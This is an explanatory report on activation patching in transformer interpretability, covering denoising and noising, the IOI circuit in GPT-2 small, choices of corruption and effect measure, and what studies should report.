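# Activation patching for locating causes inside neural networks: strengths, thresholds and false positives

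## How activation patching works and what it can show

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input, takes the value that one part computed, inserts it into a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call patching and its derivatives the field's "de facto standard instruments" for attributing causes.

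A patching study usually produces a list of the parts of a network that matter for some behaviour. That list depends on a threshold, the smallest effect at which a part counts as identified, and on every choice the researcher made before setting it, starting with the inputs.

### The parts that researchers patch

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. A head gives every earlier token a weight, and researchers say it "attends" to the tokens with large weights.

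Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add their outputs to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at one position as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads of that layer add, and m(l) is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

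Patching is convenient because each attention head's output is added to the residual stream as a separate term, so a researcher can swap one head's output and leave the others in that layer unchanged. Every later layer takes the residual stream as input, so the swap can affect the model's output directly or through later heads and MLPs.

In this report, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can patch: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a connection between two parts (an edge). Many of the examples come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

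### Three runs and one number

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with two landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations of all the components under study. The right answer is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
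3. In the patched run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

If the third run produces "Paris", the patched component carried enough information to switch the answer. Researchers repeat the third run for each component and compare the results. They choose prompts with the same number of tokens so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

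A single component seldom flips the answer outright, so the comparison needs a graded measure. A common one is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome" in all three runs. Zhang and Nanda then put the patching effect on a common scale:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching one MLP layer raises it from −2 to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half of the gap. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores the clean logit difference scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range. A patch that lowers the logit difference to −3.5 scores −0.25, and one that raises it to 4.6 scores 1.1. Studies normally report the average over many prompt pairs.

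The effects of separate components need not add up to 1, because components pass information to one another, so an effect of 0.5 doesn't mean that a component contributes half of the result. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that an activation stored from layer N of the clean run already reflects the clean values of everything before it. A large effect therefore shows that information about the difference between the two prompts passes through that component, but the network may have computed this information several layers earlier.

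### Two directions and a shortcut

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see how much the model's performance drops. Its score uses the same scale but measures the drop from the clean run, (LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD corrupted), so 1 means the single patch reduced LD as much as corrupting the whole prompt did.

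Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as testing whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as testing whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can rank the same components quite differently because they hold the rest of the network in different states.

Either way, the cost is one patched run per component per prompt pair. That means 144 runs for the heads of GPT-2 small, and tens of thousands if the components are its MLP neurons. Attribution patching avoids this with a first-order estimate:

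effect ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · ∂LD/∂a

Here a is the component's activation, and ∂LD/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes as each number in a changes. For denoising, the researcher takes the gradient in the corrupted run. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing the result by LD clean − LD corrupted puts it on the normalised scale. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

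This is a straight-line extrapolation. It is exact if the logit difference changes linearly as the activation moves from its corrupted to its clean value. Otherwise, its error is the difference between the actual change and the straight-line estimate. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such approximations to speed up the search in large models.

### Where the method came from

The idea has at least two roots. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits an effect according to the routes it takes. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also influences their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator.

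Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. For their example prompt, "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define a neuron's indirect effect as the proportional change in the ratio when the prompt still reads "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it would have had for "man". This is effectively activation patching, though they didn't use that name. On a second dataset, intervening on 10 heads of GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all 144, which was early evidence that a few components can account for much of a behaviour.

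Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, arrived at the same operation by asking whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first computes the sum of the first two at some internal location. We run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the value at that location with the one it had for (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They call this swap an interchange intervention. It is a more demanding test than checking whether the output changed, because the output must match a specific value predicted in advance. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later developed the approach into a general theory that also covers variables spread across many neurons.

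Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, recalls facts. They corrupted prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points and attention contributions at 1.6, and they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

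### The IOI circuit

The study that most later work measures itself against is Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Its subject is indirect object identification, or IOI: completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. (A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".)

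Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the task. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Job in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to |
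| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if a researcher disables the name movers |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, with help from the previous-token heads |
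| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |

The team found these groups by working backwards from the output with a refinement called path patching. An ordinary patch can influence everything downstream of the component, but path patching confines the change to chosen routes. The researcher patches one attention head, freezes every other head at its original output, records the resulting input to a chosen receiver, and reruns the network with only that input changed.

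Wang and colleagues always patched in the noising direction, inserting activations from sentences with three unrelated names into ordinary IOI sentences. With the output as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply, while patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 made it rise. They then used the first three heads, the name movers, as receivers to find the S-inhibition heads, and worked back from those to the heads in the early layers.

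Establishing what each head does took further experiments. The name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, each name mover placed that name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence is weaker for the duplicate-token and induction heads, where the team say they left out some checks for lack of time.

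### What an intervention adds to observation

Activation patching changes an activation and measures the effect, whereas older tools for studying networks mostly observe. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the gender of a noun, from the network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the information is present in those vectors, but the network may never use it. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role. Similarly, a map of attention weights shows which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the output depends on what the head does there.

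*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares how selective features are with how much they affect a model's output. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many candidate features, on GPT-2 small doing the IOI task. He picked ten features that were much more active when a particular name was the indirect object than when it was the subject, and removed them one at a time. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when the name was the indirect object, yet removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and removing it lowered the difference by 1.16. Across the ten features, selectivity and causal effect correlated at −0.56. With so few data points, the negative correlation could easily be chance, but the results for "Sid" and "Jane"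 are enough to show that selectivity can't stand in for causal effect.

Patching also lets a researcher compare what a network does with and without an intervention on the same input, a comparison that causal research in other fields usually cannot make. A doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns what drug B would have done to the same patient at the same moment. Vig and colleagues note that they can produce a network's output for the same sentence under any intervention they like, and Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". The patching effect for one pair of prompts can therefore be calculated without sampling error or hidden confounders. Uncertainty enters when the researcher averages over some prompts and generalises to others, or draws conclusions that the calculation doesn't support.

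Patching removes only the information that differs between the two prompts, whereas setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries. A researcher can therefore choose which difference to trace by choosing the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching with activations from the same phrase in Italian identifies those that handle the language.

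Wang and colleagues used patching to test whether the S-inhibition heads signal to the name movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid, and found that they signal both. In unaltered IOI sentences the logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions. It fell to −0.99 when they used sentences with the same repeated name but with the first two names swapped, which means the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. Zeroing the heads would have removed both signals at once.

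### A rerun in 2026

In his preprint, Munigety also repeats the search for IOI heads, this time by denoising. He built pairs of clean and corrupted prompts that differed only in the two names. He first patched the residual stream at every layer and position across 30 such pairs, then patched each head's output at the last token. On the normalised scale, the three name movers of the published circuit scored +1.02 (head 9.9), +0.32 (head 9.6) and +0.11 (head 10.0). Head 10.7 had the strongest negative effect he reports, −0.54.

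The match is reassuring, since the original team patched in the opposite direction, with a different corruption, and used path patching. But Munigety's claim that patching "recovers the canonical IOI circuit" is too strong. His head-by-head search identified four of the 26 heads. His prompt pairs also keep the two names in the same order, so the position signal is the same in both runs and patching cannot detect it. This is the stronger of the two signals that the S-inhibition heads carry. That search also did not patch at the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads act.

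Munigety also mislabels head 10.7. He calls it a backup head and treats its negative score as characteristic of one, but in the circuit he cites, 10.7 is a negative name mover, not one of the eight backup heads. The confusion may have arisen because 10.7 does take part in the compensation when the name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues disabled them, the effect of 10.7 on the logit difference changed from negative to positive. The score of −0.54 in the intact network shows that inserting the clean output of 10.7 pushes the logit difference the wrong way, but it isn't evidence of compensation. Other experiments, like the tests of copying and attention that gave the name movers their title, are needed to determine whether the head hedges the prediction, stands in for other heads or does something else.

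### What can count as an error

Nobody has a definitive list of the components behind a trained language model's behaviour, but terms like "false positive" are still useful when tied to a specific claim. A false positive is a component that researchers identify but that does not play the role they claim for it in the behaviour. A missed component plays a role, but the researchers do not identify it. Both depend on how the researchers define the behaviour, which prompts they cover, and what role they assign to the component.

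Head 10.7 is a correct identification if the claim is that it affects the logit difference on IOI sentences, but a false positive if the claim is that it is a backup name mover. Similarly, a component might raise the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally because it detects that some name should come next. A study of how the network chooses between the names can rightly omit this component, but a study of how the network comes to produce "Mary" at all should include it. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching results support claims only about the distribution of prompts in the experiment, so a head that is inactive on one set of sentences may be indispensable on another.

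The backup name movers contribute little in the intact network but matter once other heads fail. A list of the heads responsible for the behaviour is incomplete without them only if "the behaviour" includes what the network does when damaged.

Researchers often judge patching results against a published circuit. Zhang and Nanda did so when they patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. Every head that their rule picked out belonged to the IOI circuit, but with the logit difference as the measure they found only one of the three name movers, and they described the result as far from complete. These omissions are judged against Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads, which is itself uncertain. Wang and colleagues kept eight backup heads by a cut-off that they call arbitrary. They also did not patch MLPs, although GPT-2 small can no longer do the task once all the MLPs after the first layer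 are disabled. A head outside the 26 may therefore still matter, and a study that identifies an MLP may be correct.

When researchers compile a transformer from a written program, they know the role of each part and can check patching results against it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers. In 99 of them, the effect of patching a component never depended on the state of the rest of the network. In GPT-2 it often does, so the error rate of patching on compiled transformers is probably a poor guide to its error rate on a trained model.

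## Choosing the prompts, the direction of the patch and the measure of effect

A threshold can only sort the effects an experiment produces. If a head scores zero because the clean and corrupted prompts share the information it carries, researchers won't find it by lowering the threshold. They therefore largely determine which components they will identify before they measure any effects, when they choose the prompts, the direction of the patch, the output measure and the number of layers to patch at once.

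Zhang and Nanda ran what they believe was the first systematic test of how much these choices matter. They varied all of them except the direction of the patch, since all their experiments used denoising.

### Random noise or a different word

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. The first, used in causal tracing, adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens (their vectors before the first layer). They set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the embeddings. The second replaces the key tokens with related ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it produces vectors that the network never received in training, whereas token replacement gives the network an ordinary sentence.

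"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" tests factual recall with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. When the subject was corrupted with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. When it was replaced with the other subject in the pair, the peak was barely visible. The noise peak was two to five times as high across the window sizes tested, so a threshold at 60% of that peak would select some of the middle layers under noise but none under replacement.

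When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on addition and subtraction, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate the peak, and no fixed correction could convert one kind of result into the other.

In the IOI task, the corruption methods identified different heads as important. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts, either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. In a separate experiment, they corrupted only the first two names. They patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect.

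| Names corrupted | Method | Measure | Heads with a positive effect | Heads with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
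| First two names | Replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names | Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| First two names | Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names | Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

In the published circuit, head 0.10 is a duplicate-token head that helps with the task, but under noise it had a negative effect, as if it hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely removed the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly, so they suspect that the noise breaks its normal behaviour.

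Noise also disturbed heads much later in the network. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Replacement preserves this pattern and swaps the roles of the two names, but noise split the attention, putting 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, the normalised logit difference reached 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise, so the same heads looked about half as important under noise. They call this tentative evidence that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information they wanted to trace.

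All the heads in the table belong to the published circuit, so the main error on this task was missing heads. Other tasks may also produce false positives. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. With the logit difference as the measure, both methods detected heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4. Replacement also detected 6.9 and 8.11, which earlier studies had found. Noise missed those two and instead detected 0.9 and 8.10, along with three heads that appeared to hurt performance. The extra heads may or may not be false positives, but a researcher who used only noise would have proposed a different circuit.

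A newer test suggests that the choice of corruption method matters most in the early layers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase with either Gaussian noise or common English words such as "the" and "of", then restored the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. At layer 3, the patch recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words, but at layers 7, 15 and 31 the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

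Kulumba and colleagues think the noise damaged the neighbouring tokens so badly that the heads in layers 4 to 7 had nothing usable to combine with the restored vector. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise also made the model produce nonsense, such as repeated characters and fragments of code. They warn that noise inflates recovery figures, but at layer 3 it lowered them. Their claim that the overall pattern is the same under both methods is better supported for the later layers. Any threshold between 1% and 47% would include layer 3 in one experiment and exclude it in the other.

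### Which words to change

In the IOI task, the choice of which names to corrupt mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names, they found all three under every combination of method and measure except replacement measured by probability, but they no longer found the S-inhibition and induction heads.

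The published circuit offers an explanation. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". The name movers can still copy either name, and only the signal about which one to avoid has changed. Restoring an S-inhibition head helps repair that signal for all the name movers at once. Now suppose the corrupted prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". Repairing the signal achieves little, because the prompt contains no "Mary" to attend to. The patch has to bring in the output of a head that has already copied "Mary" from the clean prompt.

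Replacing the second "John" identified seven of the 26 heads in the circuit, with the logit difference as the measure. Replacing the first two names identified five. Together, the two experiments identified nine heads, so they missed most of the circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe what researchers can trace by corrupting the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" in different ways.

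| Names in the corrupted prompt, in order | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which of the two names is repeated | The name and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary, John, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
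| John, Mary, Alice | No name is repeated | How the model registers a repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names and the repetition | All the components relevant to the task |

They recommend narrow changes for exploration, because these help show what each component tracks. For checking a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

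The same question comes up in any task with several relevant words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, starts from the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption changes "apple" to "ada", and another changes the letter from "a" to "p". Both change the right answer from 1 to 2, but the first is used to trace information about the word, and the second to trace information about the letter being counted.

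In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment examines how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise warns that different corruption techniques can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

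Evidence from a protein model called ESM-3 is more reassuring. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for the circuit that detects repeated sequences and tried several ways of corrupting the repeats. The resulting circuits shared a core of components, but some corruptions produced circuits with extra components. The core therefore seems fairly reliable in this case, while the rest of the circuit depends on the corruption.

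Because the two prompts must match in length, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves out corruptions that delete or insert words. The corruption must also change the answer if the aim is to find the components that produce it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reserves paraphrases and irrelevant insertions for checking whether a finished circuit is robust. When a paraphrase leaves the answer intact, the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal, so the denominator of the normalised effect is close to zero.

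### Noising and denoising

The direction of the patch can hide a component completely. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with three components, where A and B feed into C and only C connects to the output. Let 1 stand for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value. If C is an AND gate, it takes the value 1 only when A and B are both 1. If C is an OR gate, it takes the value 1 when at least one of them is 1.

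| Gate | Direction | Patch A only | Patch B only | Patch C only | Components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | 0 AND 1 = 0: breaks the behaviour | 1 AND 0 = 0: breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour | A, B, C |
| AND | Denoising | 1 AND 0 = 0: no change | 0 AND 1 = 0: no change | Restores the behaviour | C |
| OR | Noising | 0 OR 1 = 1: no change | 1 OR 0 = 1: no change | Breaks the behaviour | C |
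| OR | Denoising | 1 OR 0 = 1: restores the behaviour | 0 OR 1 = 1: restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | A, B, C |

Where the table shows no change, A and B have an effect of exactly zero, so no threshold can separate them from a component unrelated to the task.

AND gates can arise when one component depends on another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embeddings of the two words breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising finds only the neuron, because when the head alone is restored, the neuron receives "Nobel" with a random word and still doesn't fire.

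OR gates can arise when components back each other up, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, report that most methods for finding circuits use noising, which misses inputs to OR gates. Speeding up the search with a gradient estimate, as in attribution patching, doesn't help, because by their analysis an estimate in the noising direction detects none of these inputs.

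Chen and colleagues also consider components that add their inputs. Patching A then moves C part of the way whatever B is doing, so both noising and denoising reveal A's effect. They used these differences to sort the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They labelled an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising found it, and as additive if both did. To test the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. As the labels predict, removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two additive edges did considerably more damage than removing one.

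The labels still depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, some additive edges will appear only on the noising list and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues kept the two lists about equally long, which reduced the mismatch in their tests.

They also tested whether a search that uses both directions finds a better circuit than noising alone, comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges, from 100 to 5,000, on three tasks. Removing the combined circuit disrupted the model's behaviour more, which suggests that it contained more of the edges the model relies on. But when they ran each circuit by itself, the two reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so a study that used only this second test would find no benefit from combining the directions.

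Sometimes noising and denoising differ only in which prompt is labelled clean. For example, inserting an activation from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" is noising if the Eiffel Tower prompt counts as clean, and denoising if the Colosseum prompt does. The normalised logit difference gives the same score in both cases, because exchanging the prompts and their answers turns one formula into the other. Zhang and Nanda used each of their fact prompts in both roles, so their averages for these prompts mix the two directions. In such an average, an input to an AND gate that scores 1 in one direction and 0 in the other would score 0.5.

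*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) is more transparent because it reports separate denoising results for the change from a short-term to a long-term answer and for the reverse, using 160 prompt pairs and the model Qwen3-4B. Readers can see whether a component matters in both directions or only in one. This comparison isn't possible when the corrupted prompt breaks the task, as three unrelated names do in the IOI sentence, because there is then no second right answer to restore.

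### What to measure

Whereas the logit difference compares only two answers, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output with that of the clean run:

KL = Σ P clean(t) · log(P clean(t) / P(t))

The sum is over every token t, where P clean(t) is the token's probability in the clean run and P(t) is its probability in the run under study. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. The patching effect is how much the patch reduces the divergence.

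| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | The right answer against a chosen wrong one | Can rise because a patch damages the wrong answer |
| Log-probability | The right answer against all other tokens | Levels off once the right answer is the top guess |
| Probability | The right answer against all other tokens | Hides effects near 0 and 1 and magnifies them in between |
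| KL divergence | Any change in the whole output | Reacts to changes that have nothing to do with the task |
| Accuracy | Whether the right answer comes first | Ignores any effect that doesn't change the first answer |

Measuring effects by probability can hide a harmful component, because probability can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the IOI sentence with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to about 0.0005. The effect of a denoising patch is the probability after the patch minus this baseline, so even the most harmful component can't score below about −0.0005, while a helpful one could score almost 1. This measure missed both negative name movers. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected them.

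When probability is the measure, milder corruption makes harmful components easier to detect because the probability has further to fall. Replacing only the second "John" left "Mary" with a probability of 0.03, and the probability measure detected head 10.7 but not 11.10. Adding noise to the second "John" left "Mary" with 0.13, and the measure detected both heads. Strong corruption is still usually welcome because it widens the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

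Probability distorts the comparison even for helpful components. Suppose only two answers compete and a head adds 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. The same contribution raises the probability of the right answer from 0.7% to 4.7% if the difference was −5, but from 27% to 73% if it was −1. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because components' contributions to the residual stream also add up in the logits, to a good approximation.

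The choice of measure can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. In the factual recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of patching the MLPs over all layers, once at the last token of the subject and once at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the total at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference. Token replacement with probability therefore strongly supports the claim that MLPs recall facts at the last subject token, while noise with the logit difference shows a larger total effect at the middle tokens.

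Accuracy misses effects that are too small to flip the answer. If the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −2, patching a head that raises the difference to −0.1 closes almost a third of the gap, but accuracy doesn't change because the wrong answer still ranks above the right one. If other patches have already brought the difference to −0.1, a head that adds only 0.2 may flip the answer, and the whole change in accuracy is then attributed to that head. Accuracy in effect has a threshold near a logit difference of zero, which the researcher can't adjust afterwards. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more suitable for checking whether the model still gets the answer right with a finished circuit.

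KL divergence doesn't require the researcher to choose a wrong answer, and it measures any change in the output distribution from the clean run. On the IOI task with the second "John" replaced, it detected the same heads as the logit difference. With the first two names replaced, it detected the three name movers but neither of the negative name movers. It also can't distinguish a head that helps the model choose between "Mary" and "John" from one that raises both names equally.

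The logit difference can also produce false positives. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Any patch that damages the model and makes its output more uniform will lower that answer's probability, and the logit difference will rise even if the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the correct and wrong answers separately to see which one changed.

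Dividing by a baseline can also exaggerate small differences. Zhang and Nanda examined a measure, taken from earlier work on arithmetic, that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Under token replacement that probability is usually tiny, so the division turns small differences between layers into extremely sharp peaks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses a raw difference for patching because a normalised version reacted too strongly to small logit changes when the model was already suppressing the right answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models weigh the sources they are given, uses a normalised recovery score but caps the most extreme values, because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is near zero for some prompts.

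Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, which takes very little extra work once the runs are finished. A result that holds across measures is stronger evidence than a result on only one. When the measures give different results, they trust the logit difference most.

### Patching several layers at once

If patching single layers has small effects, a researcher can patch a window of neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did to locate factual recall. This gives clearer peaks, but a peak at layer 15 then shows the effect of patching a group of layers around it.

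Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches directly. They patched a window of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and recorded the joint effect, then patched the same layers one at a time and added up the results. With a window of five layers, for example, they compared the joint effect around layer 4 with the sum of the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. If the layers acted independently, the two numbers would match. They used noise and probability, as in the original causal tracing experiments, and found that the joint effect had the higher peak:

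| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint effect, relative to the summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer results had only a weak peak, around layer 15. With other combinations of corruption and measure, the window's peak was typically at least 20% above the sum of the single-layer results. Zhang and Nanda suggest that patching a whole window may stop corrupted information from passing between its layers, which a single patch can't do. They also suggest that the layers may perform some computation together that none of them can complete alone.

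The effect of patching a window of adjacent layers together can in principle differ widely from the sum of their separate effects. If two layers are both necessary, as in an AND gate, denoising either one alone has an effect of 0 and denoising both has an effect of 1. If either layer is sufficient, denoising each one alone has an effect of 1, so the separate effects sum to 2 although the joint effect is still 1. Researchers therefore need single-layer results before they can credit a window's effect to its middle layer or divide it among the layers.

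Windows also make the location less precise. One important layer raises the score of every window that contains it, so with ten-layer windows it can appear as a plateau ten layers wide. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects seem small.

### What a study should state, and what recent studies use

A reader needs the following details to judge which components an experiment could have found:

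- the clean and corrupted prompts, including which tokens differ, whether the right answer changes, and how many pairs the study used;
- the scale of the noise and the number of random draws, if the study used noise;
- whether it inserted clean activations into the corrupted run or the reverse;
- the type of component, the token positions, and how many layers each patch covered;
- the formula for the effect, including any wrong answer used for comparison and any baseline in the denominator.

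Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow the advice to use matched prompts, though such a small selection can't establish what the whole field does. Mueller and colleagues provide a fixed set of counterfactual prompts for their benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that kept those prompts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) pairs each clean prompt with one of the same token length that changes the answer but preserves the structure of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does much the same, and for the IOI task it uses three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did.

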